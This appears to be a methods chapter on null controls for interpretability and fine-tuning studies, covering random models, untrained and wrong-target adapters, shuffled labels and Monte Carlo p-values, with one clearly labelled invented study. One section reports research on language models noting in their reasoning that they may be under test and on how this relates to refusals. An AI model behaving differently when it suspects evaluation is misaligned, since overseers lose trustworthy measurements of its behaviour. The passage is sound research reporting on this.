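An adapter can also learn how to do a test without learning the material it covers. *Mostly Reading* examines this with 150 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each trained on one Wikipedia article and eight questions and answers about it. In an open-book test, the prompt contained the article and a held-out question. The base model scored 0.504 for word overlap with the right answer, while the adapters, each tested on its own article, averaged 0.822. This gain could reflect stored knowledge of the articles or practice at answering this kind of question.

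The control applied adapters that had been through the same training on other articles. For a control with score s, the share of the gain it recovers is

(s − base) / (own adapter − base)

In collections of 16 or more articles, adapters for articles outside the collection recovered 82% of the open-book gain (95% interval 77% to 87%). The articles' own adapters scored 0.330 higher than the base model on these questions. About 0.27 of that difference came from something every adapter had learned, and only about 0.06 could come from the particular article.

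The study also ran a test without the article in the prompt, in which the model filled a blank in a sentence stating one of the facts. No adapter had seen this form in training. The articles' own adapters led by 0.105, and the other adapters recovered 2% of that lead, with an interval of −19% to 17%. The test can detect shared knowledge, since a single adapter trained on a whole collection recovered 94%. The adapters had therefore stored some content, but the open-book test mostly measured a tendency to extract answers from supplied text.

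An untrained adapter would probably not have revealed this shared habit. Its random weights are unlikely to teach a model to answer questions in a new template, so it would have scored about the same as the base model or lower, and the whole open-book gain would have looked like learning from the article. The base model took the test in the adapters' training template instead of its usual chat format. *Mostly Reading* notes that some of the gain may come from getting used to that template, which could explain part of the shared habit.

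Two further sets of adapters separated the questions from the text and showed that the stored facts came from the text. Adapters trained on an article's questions without the article scored 0.773 on the open-book test, close to the full adapters, but scored 0.132 below the base model on the blank-filling test. Adapters trained on one article's questions paired with another article's text gained 0.056 on facts from that text and showed no clear change on facts from the article the questions were about.

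These comparisons nearly led to a wrong conclusion because a default setting in the training library cut every example at 1,024 tokens. The article came before the question and answer, so for 44% of the articles, no training example kept any part of its answer. Under that setting, adapters trained without the article beat those trained with it by 0.168 on the open-book test. With a longer limit, the adapters trained without the article scored 0.049 lower than the others. The code raised no error, and the researchers were ready to report the first result. Printing the end of a few training examples from each group would have exposed the problem.

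The researchers first ran the blank-filling test with adapters merged into a model at a different numerical precision from the one used in training. Correcting the mismatch changed whether the interval excluded zero in 8 of 22 comparisons with the random choice of adapter.

### Shuffled and reversed preferences

The most closely matched wrong-target adapters train on the same examples as the real one and differ only in what they are trained to do with them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses them to find out which part of training enables a model to detect tampering with its activations. The researchers add a vector for a concept, such as bread, to the residual stream and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. The detection margin is the rate of "yes" answers with an injection minus the rate without one, so a model that always gives the same answer has a margin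 of zero.

OLMo-3.1-32B has public checkpoints from several stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, its margin was −11.5 percentage points, meaning it reported injections more often when there were none than when there was one. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the margin was +9.8. DPO trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. To find out which aspects of DPO mattered, the researchers trained adapters on the supervised fine-tuning checkpoint, using 5,000 pairs for one epoch.

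| Adapter training | Detection margin (points) | Change from the starting checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 | +25.9 |
| DPO, shuffled pairs | +0.6 | +12.1 |
| DPO, reversed pairs | −21.8 | −10.3 |
| Supervised, preferred responses only | −13.5 | −2.0 |
| Supervised, rejected responses only | −16.2 | −4.7 |

The controls show that the direction of the preferences matters. Shuffling the pairs removed nearly all of the positive margin, and reversing them pushed the margin well below its starting value, so neither the extra training nor the DPO loss is enough on its own. Showing the model good responses without the rejected ones did not help either. The subject of the examples mattered much less. Leaving out any one domain still gave margins of +8.3 to +14.2, and training on a single domain gave +3.8 to +14.9.

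Although the margin after shuffled training was only +0.6, it was 12.1 points higher than at the starting checkpoint, a gain 47% as large as that from standard training. The shuffled adapter may have made the model say "no" almost all the time, which would bring any negative margin close to zero. Any disturbance of the weights might also do the same.

An untrained adapter on the same checkpoint would help to tell these apart, but the paper's table of conditions does not include one. If its margin was also near zero, DPO would not be needed to explain the shuffled result. If its margin stayed near −11.5, something about preference training must have moved the margin even without consistent preferences. The main finding would stand either way, because it rests on the 13.8-point difference between the standard and shuffled adapters, both of which were trained.

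Other results in the paper make the missing control worth running. In a different model, Gemma 3 27B, removing a single direction linked to refusal raised detection of injections from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. Detection is evidently sensitive to fairly simple changes, and an adapter might weaken refusal by accident.

The choice of measure also affects what these controls can catch. In the paper, models both detected an injection and named the concept 7.0% of the time after standard DPO, 3.6% with shuffled pairs and 4.6% after supervised training on rejected responses. By this measure alone, the adapter trained on rejected responses would look better than the official DPO checkpoint (3.5%), even though it reported injections more often when none had taken place.

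### Shuffled signs in a looped model

A scrambled twin can also explain a side effect. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied a model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. Probes on its activations could partly predict whether an answer would be correct, and Kirin looked for ways to improve answers using such signals. Kirin trained one adapter on examples that paired correct answers with adding a fixed direction to the activations, and incorrect answers with subtracting it. If the model had learned this link, adding the direction at test time should have raised its success rate. Kirin trained a twin adapter in the same way, but with the signs shuffled.

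Adding the direction raised the success rate by 0.008 with the trained adapter and lowered it by 0.011 with its twin. The difference was 0.019 (95% interval −0.044 to 0.081, on 90 held-out questions). The results show no sign of a benefit, but as Kirin points out, the test cannot rule out a gain of a few percentage points. Narrowing the interval to ±3 percentage points would take about 390 questions, assuming the same variability.

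The twin was more informative about the damage. The trained adapter lowered the model's plain accuracy by 9.4 points, and without a control this loss might have been attributed to linking the direction to correctness. But the twin lowered it by 7.2 points, so most of the loss probably came from something the two had in common. One candidate is the training data, which included incorrect answers for both. Testing an untrained adapter could show whether the loss required any training.

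### A comparison that could not decide

Scrambled labels are an informative control only if everything else stays the same. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) tested models pretrained on EEG, which are scalp recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In one experiment, Zare adapted a model called REVE to labelled Western recordings, then evaluated it on diagnosis using recordings from a Korean hospital. The average AUROC was 0.8397 with adapters trained on correct labels and 0.8392 with adapters trained on scrambled labels.

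The near-tie suggests that the adapters learned nothing useful from the diagnoses. However, the two groups differed in more than their labels.

| | Correct labels | Scrambled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.8397 | 0.8392 |
| Runs | 3 | 5 |
| Maximum epochs | 20 | 10 |
| Epochs without improvement before stopping | 5 | 3 |

The seeds did not match either. If correct labels raised the score by 0.02 and longer training lowered it by the same amount through overfitting to the Western recordings, the averages would be equal even though the labels mattered. Zare therefore calls the comparison unmatched and does not treat it as a test of equivalence. A three-way version of the task has similar problems. One run with correct labels scored 0.7074 and five with scrambled labels averaged 0.7039, but the final classifiers had different settings, and the run with correct labels had no recorded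 seed.

Even with matched training, the study would have lacked a baseline. The adapted models received the Korean signals in microvolts, while the unadapted model received them in volts and used a different classifier. It is therefore unclear whether adaptation improved the diagnosis. If it did not, scrambling the labels could not have removed any benefit. An untrained adapter with the same units and classifier as the adapted models would provide the baseline.

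Zare got a clearer result from a different control on the same hospital's recordings, comparing the pretrained REVE model with randomly initialised copies on the three-way diagnosis, using identical inputs, data splits and classifiers. The random copies averaged 0.667 and the pretrained model 0.570, and the random copy scored higher in each of the three paired runs.

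## Choosing a panel of controls and testing against it

Two controls on the same result can lead to opposite conclusions. Zare also tested BIOT, a smaller pretrained EEG model, on telling people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. A probe on BIOT's activations had an AUROC of 0.836. When Zare shuffled the diagnoses and refitted the probe 100 times, the average AUROC fell to 0.503, so the probe depended on the real diagnoses. But a probe on a randomly initialised copy of BIOT scored 0.835. The shuffled-label result supports a claim that the activations contain information about the diagnosis, but the random copy's score undermines a claim that pretraining put it there.

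Which control matters depends on the claim, so a researcher should write the claim down before choosing a panel.

### A panel for each kind of claim

Each panel below is the smallest that removes the main rival explanations. The last column lists what remains open even if the result passes.

| Claim | Smallest adequate panel | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present in the activations | Held-out data; shuffled labels | Whether training put it there, and whether the model uses it |
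| The model learned a feature | A word-count or embedding baseline; several random-initialised models; re-randomised models with trained embeddings. For an SAE feature, also an SAE with a frozen random decoder | Whether the model uses the feature |
| The network implements an algorithm | The same range of alignment maps fitted to random models; test items with new names or numbers; a rival algorithm; swaps that should change nothing | Whether some untested algorithm fits equally well |
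| A mechanism appears at a given step | The step-0 checkpoint; neighbouring checkpoints; two fits to the same checkpoint, as a noise floor; re-randomised copies of each checkpoint | Whether other training runs have the same timing |
| Fine-tuning installed a mechanism | The same measurement on the base model; untrained adapters with the trained singular values; a wrong-target adapter | Whether the base model already had the mechanism in a form the measurement misses |
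| Behaviour changed | The base model or preceding checkpoint, with the same prompts and sampling settings; repeated samples | Why it changed. Blaming the training content requires untrained and wrong-target adapters too |

The first row has no random model because information that survives random layers is still present.

*Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?* (2026) includes a similar table for models trained on gene activity in individual cells, with a matched control and a verdict for each analysis. In one analysis, 9.0% and 12.6% of trained SAE features at two layers passed an enrichment test, compared with 39.1% and 39.8% of random directions. In another, most of the roughly 253 dimensions that a model's stored gene vectors seemed to use were left over from initialisation. Subtracting a scaled copy of the vectors' starting values reduced the number to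 9, while a score for biological content rose slightly, from 0.504 to 0.547.

Even a size-matched control can mislead if the comparison mixes sizes. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines circuits, the small sets of connections that supposedly produce a behaviour, and measures how often two defensible analyses lead to different claims. Across all sizes, the claims differed in 73% of pairs for discovered circuits and 68% for random ones, so the discovered circuits looked less stable. Very large random circuits had lowered the random average because they touch every component of the model and can lead to only one claim. Among circuits of equal size, the claims differed in 27% of pairs for discovered circuits and 42% for random ones.

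When a claim needs several controls, the result has to beat all of them. Each test can use the usual significance threshold of 0.05, because a false claim is accepted only if it passes every test. A correction is needed when passing any one of several tests would be enough, as when several layers are tested and an effect in any of them would count. The strictest audit in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) compares each result with the largest 95th percentile among all its families of null models. The study screened 141 hypotheses, and at least 15 with large raw effects failed under strict controls. One effect was positive in all 24 comparisons but failed the controls in all six groups of data.

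### Why a random model is no control for behaviour

A random-initialised language model produces strings of unrelated tokens. It never refuses a request, solves a problem or follows an instruction, so it scores at the floor on most behavioural tests. Suppose a study claims that reinforcement learning made a model refuse more often. The random model will refuse 0% of requests whether the claim is right or the increase came from a change in the prompts, so its score can't help decide between the two explanations. The score can only help to check the judge, which is faulty if it finds refusals in random tokens.

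*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) shows how to compare training checkpoints instead. Bharadwaj and Kirk wanted to know which part of training leads the model to write in its reasoning that it may be taking a test. They gave each checkpoint the same 444 harmful or adversarial prompts, sampled eight responses per prompt, and had a language model judge the reasoning.

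At step 0 of pretraining, no response contained the marker that ends the reasoning section, so the judge had no reasoning to read. By the end of pretraining, 68% of responses had the marker, and about 1.2% of those mentioned a test in their reasoning. Bharadwaj and Kirk therefore report two rates, one over responses with reasoning and one over all responses. The second rate, roughly 0.8% at the end of pretraining, can rise just because the model has learned the format.

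The study's most useful controls were neighbouring stages of training, because a neighbouring checkpoint can do the task and shares nearly all of the model's history. An earlier study had found about twice as much of this behaviour in OLMo 3.1 as in OLMo 3. The two share their base model and training data, and differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Across ten checkpoints from that stage, the rate rose by a factor of about 1.5 on average. It had already been high during supervised fine-tuning and had dropped sharply after DPO.

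Bharadwaj and Kirk also asked whether suspecting a test makes the model refuse more. Prompts that look like tests also tend to be ones the model would refuse anyway, so they compared responses that mention testing with responses to the same prompt that don't. Reinforcement learning seemed to widen the gap in refusals between the two, but the results varied a lot. This comparison removes differences between prompts, but it still only shows a correlation, because the model may also have judged the request more harmful in the responses that mention a test.

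Finally, they checked the training data. On 6,735 prompts shared by two stages, 21% of the supervised responses mentioned a test, which probably explains the high rate after supervised fine-tuning. However, the datasets they name are for the 7-billion-parameter models, and the reinforcement-learning checkpoints have 32 billion parameters. The DPO data are harder to reconcile with the results, because the preferred responses mentioned tests more often than the rejected ones (8% against 1.6%), which should have pushed the rate up. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model learned the lower overall rate in the preferred responses. Fine-tuning one adapter on the preferred responses alone and another on shuffled pairs would test this. For the reinforcement-learning stage, whose training responses are unavailable, the matching control would be a run with random rewards.

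### The Monte Carlo test

Random models are the right comparison for claims about internal features, and having several of them makes a simple test possible. The researcher scores the trained model and B random models by the same procedure and counts b, the number of random models that score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(B + 1)

If the trained model were another draw from the same family, it would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of finishing in the top b + 1 would be (b + 1)/(B + 1). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes this test for interpretability in general, with any measure of how well an explanation fits as the score.

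With 20 random models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If one random model matches or beats the trained one, p is 2/21, or 0.095, and the result is not significant at 0.05.

Leaving out the two 1s and using b/B is a common error. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that the false positive rate at a threshold α is then

(⌊Bα⌋ + 1)/(B + 1)

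where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 20 draws and a threshold of 0.05, this is 2/21, so the test gives false positives nearly twice as often as it should. The error also produces p-values of exactly zero, which survive any correction for multiple tests. If 30,000 true null hypotheses each had 1,000 draws, about 30 would get a p-value of zero.

*Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* explains that, with B random draws, the false positive rate is exactly α when α(B + 1) is a whole number, so 19, 99 and 999 draws are natural choices for a threshold of 0.05. With 19 draws, however, the result depends partly on which random models are drawn. A trained model that scores in the top 1% of random models would beat all 19, as it must to reach 0.05, only 83% of the time. With 99 draws it could lose to four and still reach 0.05, so it would almost always pass. Estimating a p-value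 near the threshold precisely takes far more draws. By the formula in *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, reducing its standard error to 0.005 takes about 1,900.

### What the test assumes

The test requires the trained and random scores to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that swapping them would not change their joint distribution. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Significance Tests* (2023) states that independent draws from the null family meet this requirement. Shuffled labels need a different argument. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) shows that applying any two of the allowed shuffles in turn must give another allowed shuffle. Unrestricted shuffling meets this condition, but keeping only "balanced" shuffles, in which each new group gets equal numbers from the old ones, does not and can produce too many false positives.

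Researchers usually break exchangeability by treating the trained model differently from the controls. They choose its best layer, tune the probe on it, or drop a random model that failed to converge. Any such step has to apply to all B + 1 models.

A small p-value means only that the trained model is not a typical member of this family of random networks. If the family has smaller weights than the trained model, that difference alone could explain the small p-value.

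All the models also share one set of test items, so the p-value accounts for variation in the random weights but not for the choice of items or training run. Resampling the items gives an interval that reflects the choice of items, but only more training runs can show how much the result varies between runs.

One step-0 checkpoint is too few for this test, because the smallest possible p-value with B = 1 is 0.5. PolyPythias provides ten step-0 checkpoints at each size, but even with all ten, p can't fall below 0.09, so reaching significance requires new random initialisations.

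### Testing many layers

A researcher who tests 24 layers and reports any that pass needs to correct for multiple tests. Bonferroni's method divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/24, or about 0.0021. With B draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so no layer can pass with fewer than 479 draws. At one probe per layer, that means fitting 11,496 probes to random models.

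Brain-imaging researchers face the same problem when they test thousands of points in a scan, and *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes their solution. Applied to a model's layers, it means keeping only the highest score across all layers from each of the B draws, then comparing each layer of the trained model with those B maxima. As *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, at least one false positive occurs exactly when the largest score exceeds the threshold by chance, so a threshold that limits how often this happens also limits the chance of any false positive.

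For example, if a random model scores 61, 64 and 62 at three layers, only its highest score, 64, goes into the null distribution. If the highest of 19 such maxima is 66, a trained model with scores of 65, 70 and 68 has two significant layers, each with p = 1/20. The layer that scored 65 is not significant, even if it scored higher than every random model did at that layer.

This method needs only 19 draws for 24 layers, or 456 probes instead of 11,496. It also takes into account that neighbouring layers tend to score alike, which Bonferroni's method does not. It removes the bias from choosing the trained model's best layer, because it uses every random model's best layer too.

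If random models score higher or vary more at some layers, most of the maxima will come from those layers and the test will be insensitive at the others. Standardising the scores at each layer before taking the maximum fixes this. The mean and standard deviation should come from all B + 1 models, including the trained one, so that every model is treated the same way.

### Effect sizes and spread

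With 100 draws, a trained model that beats every draw gets a p-value of 0.0099, whether it leads by one point or by thirty. A paper should therefore also report the raw gap between the trained score and the average random score, along with the standard deviation and range of the random scores. Reporting the gap only as a multiple of the standard deviation would hide its size. The standard deviation is also a rough estimate when there are few draws, with a typical error of about 16% for 20 draws and 35% for five.

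Wrong-target adapters need training, so most studies have only a few, and comparing one trained adapter with five of them can't give a p-value below 1/6. Training several copies of the real adapter lowers this limit more efficiently than training more controls. If every real adapter beats every control, the one-sided p-value is 1 divided by the number of ways to split the adapters into two groups of those sizes. With three real adapters and three controls it is 1/20, with four of each 1/70, and with five of each 1/252.

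### An invented study

The following study and all its numbers are invented. A team claims that a 24-layer language model learns, midway through training, to represent whether a plan in a text still stands or has fallen through, and that a customer-service adapter strengthens this feature. The team measures the accuracy of a linear probe on 2,000 held-out passages. The plan still stands in half of them and has fallen through in the other half. None of the passages contains a cancellation phrase from the probe's training set. Every score is for the best of the 24 layers.

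| System | Accuracy, % | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained model | 79.0 | None on its own |
| Same model, 99 label shuffles | Mean 51.8, highest 54.0 | The activations contain the information |
| Word counts, no network | 61.0 | The probe has more to work with than a list of words |
| Step-0 checkpoint | 62.4 | This run began at an ordinary level |
| 39 fresh random models | Mean 62.0, SD 1.0, highest 64.3 | Training contributed something |
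| 39 re-randomised models, trained embeddings kept | Mean 66.0, SD 1.2, highest 68.5 | The layers contributed something beyond the embeddings and the size of the weights |

No random model reached 79.0, so p is 1/40, or 0.025, for each of the two random families, and the claim passes both tests. Taking the best layer of every model already corrects for choosing among 24 layers. It also raises the average for the label shuffles slightly above 50%, because the highest of 24 scores is partly due to luck.

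The trained model scores 29 points above guessing. A model with random layers and the trained embeddings scores 16 points above guessing, so the evidence for the claim about the layers is the remaining 13 points.

To find when the feature emerged in training, the team re-randomised every checkpoint ten times, keeping that checkpoint's embeddings. Before looking at the results, they defined the onset as the first checkpoint that led its re-randomised versions by at least five points, with that lead persisting at all later checkpoints.

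| Step | Trained, % | Re-randomised copies, % | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 66.1 | 64.6 | 1.5 |
| 20,000 | 67.2 | 65.2 | 2.0 |
| 30,000 | 74.1 | 65.6 | 8.5 |
| 40,000 | 78.3 | 65.9 | 12.4 |
| 60,000 | 79.0 | 66.0 | 13.0 |

By this rule, the feature appeared between steps 20,000 and 30,000. A fixed threshold of 65% would have put the onset at step 10,000, even though the copies account for 2.5 of the 3.7 points gained by then. A second training run with another seed crossed the five-point line between steps 30,000 and 40,000. The feature therefore appeared midway through training in both runs, but a claim about step 30,000 would not hold for both.

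The adapter learned from dialogues that end with a question about whether an order is still active. The wrong-target adapters learned from dialogues of the same form, but with a final question about the delivery address. The team also tested whether each model could answer questions about the plans in the passages.

| System | Probe accuracy, % | Correct answers, % |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 79.0 | 71.0 |
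| Trained adapter, 5 seeds | 84.0 (SD 0.8) | 80.0 (SD 1.2) |
| Untrained adapter with the same singular values, 19 draws | 78.4 (SD 0.5) | 70.2 (SD 0.8) |
| Wrong-target adapter, 5 seeds | 82.5 (SD 0.9) | 79.2 (SD 1.3) |

The untrained adapters slightly lowered both scores, so a disturbance of this size does not explain the gains. The wrong-target adapters reproduced 3.5 of the 5 points gained in probe accuracy. The remaining 1.5 points (95% interval 0.3 to 2.7) are the evidence that learning about cancelled orders strengthened the feature. The wrong-target adapters also reproduced 8.2 of the 9 points gained on the answers, and the interval for the remaining 0.8 includes zero (−1.0 to 2.6). The adapter clearly improved the answers, but the team can't attribute any of the improvement to the subject of the dialogues.

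The original claim needs rewording. Midway through both runs, the layers learned a readable representation of whether a plan still stands. Fine-tuning on customer dialogues made it easier to read, mostly for reasons unrelated to cancellation. The panel contains no evidence that the model uses this representation to answer questions. To test that, the team would have to remove the probe's direction from the activations and compare the effect with that of removing a random direction of the same size.

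### Reading the patterns

If the trained model scores no higher than the random ones, the score can't support a claim about learning. The trained model may still have learned the feature. Both scores may be at the ceiling because the tool is too flexible or the test too easy, and a simpler probe or a stricter split of the data could separate them. Random models sometimes score higher than trained ones, as they did for the smallest Pythia models in the alignment experiments.

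If a trained model beats the random models, its weights contain something that theirs lack. The strength of the claim this supports depends on how far the trained model beats the strictest random models in the panel.

If an untrained adapter has the same effect as the trained one, the experiment gives no reason to think the training data caused the effect. Both are worth comparing with the base model first, because if all three score alike, there was no effect to explain. In that case, the untrained adapter may have been inactive because one of its matrices was still zero.

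If only the wrong-target adapter matches the trained one, and the untrained adapter stays near the base model, then the effect required training but not this particular content. It comes from something the two trained adapters share, such as the format of the examples, the type of text or the loss function. If a control matches only partly, the researcher should subtract its effect from the trained adapter's, as in the invented study. If neither control matches, the content probably matters, and the researcher can say what matters more precisely if the wrong-target data closely resembled the real data.

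### "No difference found" and "shown equal"

The pretrained and random versions of BIOT differed by 0.1 percentage points on the Alzheimer's task, and Zare's 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.6 to 6.0. Pretraining could have raised performance by six points or lowered it by more than four, so the failure to detect a difference does not show that the two versions perform equally well. The interval also leaves out variation between random seeds, since only one seed was used.

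To show equality, the researcher has to decide in advance the largest difference that would be negligible, then show that the confidence interval for the difference, usually a 90% interval, lies entirely within that margin. In the invented study, the 90% interval for the difference in correct answers between the trained and wrong-target adapters is −0.7 to 2.3 points. If the team had set a margin of two points, they could not call the adapters equal. With ten seeds of each and the same averages and spread, the interval would be −0.2 to 1.8 points, and they could call them equal.

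A planted signal helps show whether the analysis could have found a difference. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a system for finding meaningful features in DNA and RNA sequences, reruns its analysis on simulated labels that depend on five known features. A null result is informative only if the same analysis recovers planted features of comparable strength. For a probing study, the researcher could add a small label-dependent vector to a random model's activations and measure how large it must be for the test to detect it. If the smallest detectable signal raises accuracy by eight points, a null result is weak evidence against a five-point effect.

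### Is beating random weights too low a bar?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls this kind of correction a low bar, and Zare's seizure task shows why. A probe on the pretrained REVE model had an AUROC of 0.793, against 0.691 for random copies, and the label shuffles gave p = 0.0099. But a conventional classifier on hand-designed features reached 0.739. REVE's lead over it was 5.4 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 11.2. Pretraining had apparently taught the model something about seizures, but not clearly more than the hand-designed features capture.

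*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often features that pass a test null controls fail also have the effect their labels predict. The researchers trained SAEs on two Pythia models and labelled each feature with the next token that was most over-represented when it was active. All 16 null features, such as random directions and scrambled copies, failed the test for over-representation. The researchers then removed each of the features that passed most strongly from the model's activations. If the label was right, this should have hurt predictions of the labelled token more than other predictions. It did for 45% of the 405 features they could test, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active about as often and as strongly.

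Features that passed the null test were far more likely to show the expected effect, so the test was useful, but more than half of them still did not show it. Some of those failures could be due to the removal test, so the researchers also ran it on directions they had constructed to affect the token. In the smaller Pythia model, the removal test detected 90% of these, so the features' low success rate there (40%) is mostly not due to an insensitive test. In the larger model, removing the constructed directions often had the wrong effect, so a feature's failure there is hard to interpret.

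The objection is right that passing this comparison is weak evidence, but the control is still needed because many published results fail it. It makes sense to run the random controls first and keep the more laborious causal tests for results that pass.

### When several explanations fit

A random model cannot help choose between two explanations that fit the trained model equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network has an input X that is 0 or 1, and two internal units, A and B, that both copy X. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a proposed circuit, the researcher sets every unit outside it to 0 and checks whether the output is still right. The circuits with only A, only B, and both units all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B.

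Forcing a unit to a chosen value breaks the tie.

| Test | Network | A only | B only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B forced to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units matches the network in every row. In this example, where one candidate is exactly right, adding tests can only shorten the list of explanations that fit. A researcher who has run only the first two tests should report that either pathway is sufficient, instead of naming whichever circuit the search returned. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates, so the researcher may have to report every candidate that still fits.

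### The cost of draws

Random models need no training, but the analysis has to run on each of them. This takes little compute for linear probes but a lot for SAEs. If one SAE takes 12 hours to train, training one on a single layer of each of 19 random models would take 228 hours.

Much of this computation is avoidable. Using the maximum over layers reduces the minimum number of draws for 24 layers from 479 to 19. A researcher can also stop early when the result is clearly negative. With 99 planned draws, p can't fall below 0.06 once five random models have matched or beaten the trained one, so the remaining draws can't make the result significant. Stopping early because the result looks positive invalidates the ordinary p-value formula and requires a sequential method, such as those in *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024).

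Some null models take almost no compute. Shuffled labels and random rotations reuse stored activations, and re-initialising one block takes a single new pass through the network. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* fits a linear map from one model's activations to another's, then rotates the map at random. The map's R² on held-out data falls to about −0.96, but linear CKA, a similarity score often reported with such maps, stays the same. CKA depends only on the two sets of activations, so it can't support a claim about any particular map.

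A null that takes less compute can replace random models only if it tests the same claim. BIOT easily passed the shuffled-label test and would have looked like a success without the random copy. When running many full random models would take too much compute, running three and reporting the raw scores without a p-value is better than running a thousand shuffles that test something else. The paper could also report a full set of draws on a smaller model. Exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses rather than testing them, can reasonably omit the panel if the paper labels it as exploratory.

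### Reporting checklist

- State the claim in one sentence, including whether it concerns one model, one training run or a training recipe in general.
- Name every null model and the explanation it is meant to remove. For random models, give the initialiser, the scale of the weights and the treatment of the embeddings. For adapters, give the rank, placement, norm and singular values.
- Give the number of draws or seeds for each control, and list any runs that failed or that you left out.
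- Say which choices you made before seeing the results, including the measure, the predicted direction, the layer or the rule for choosing it, and the definition of an onset.
- Confirm that the trained and control models had the same data, processing and tuning effort.
- Report the raw score of the trained model and of every control, with the gap, the standard deviation and the range across draws.
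- Give p as (b + 1)/(B + 1), with b and B, and the correction for multiple layers or features.
- Add an interval that reflects the choice of test items, and say how many independent training runs the result covers.
- For a claim of no difference, give the margin you set in advance and the smallest planted signal the analysis could detect.
- List the explanations that still fit, and any control from the relevant panel that you did not run.
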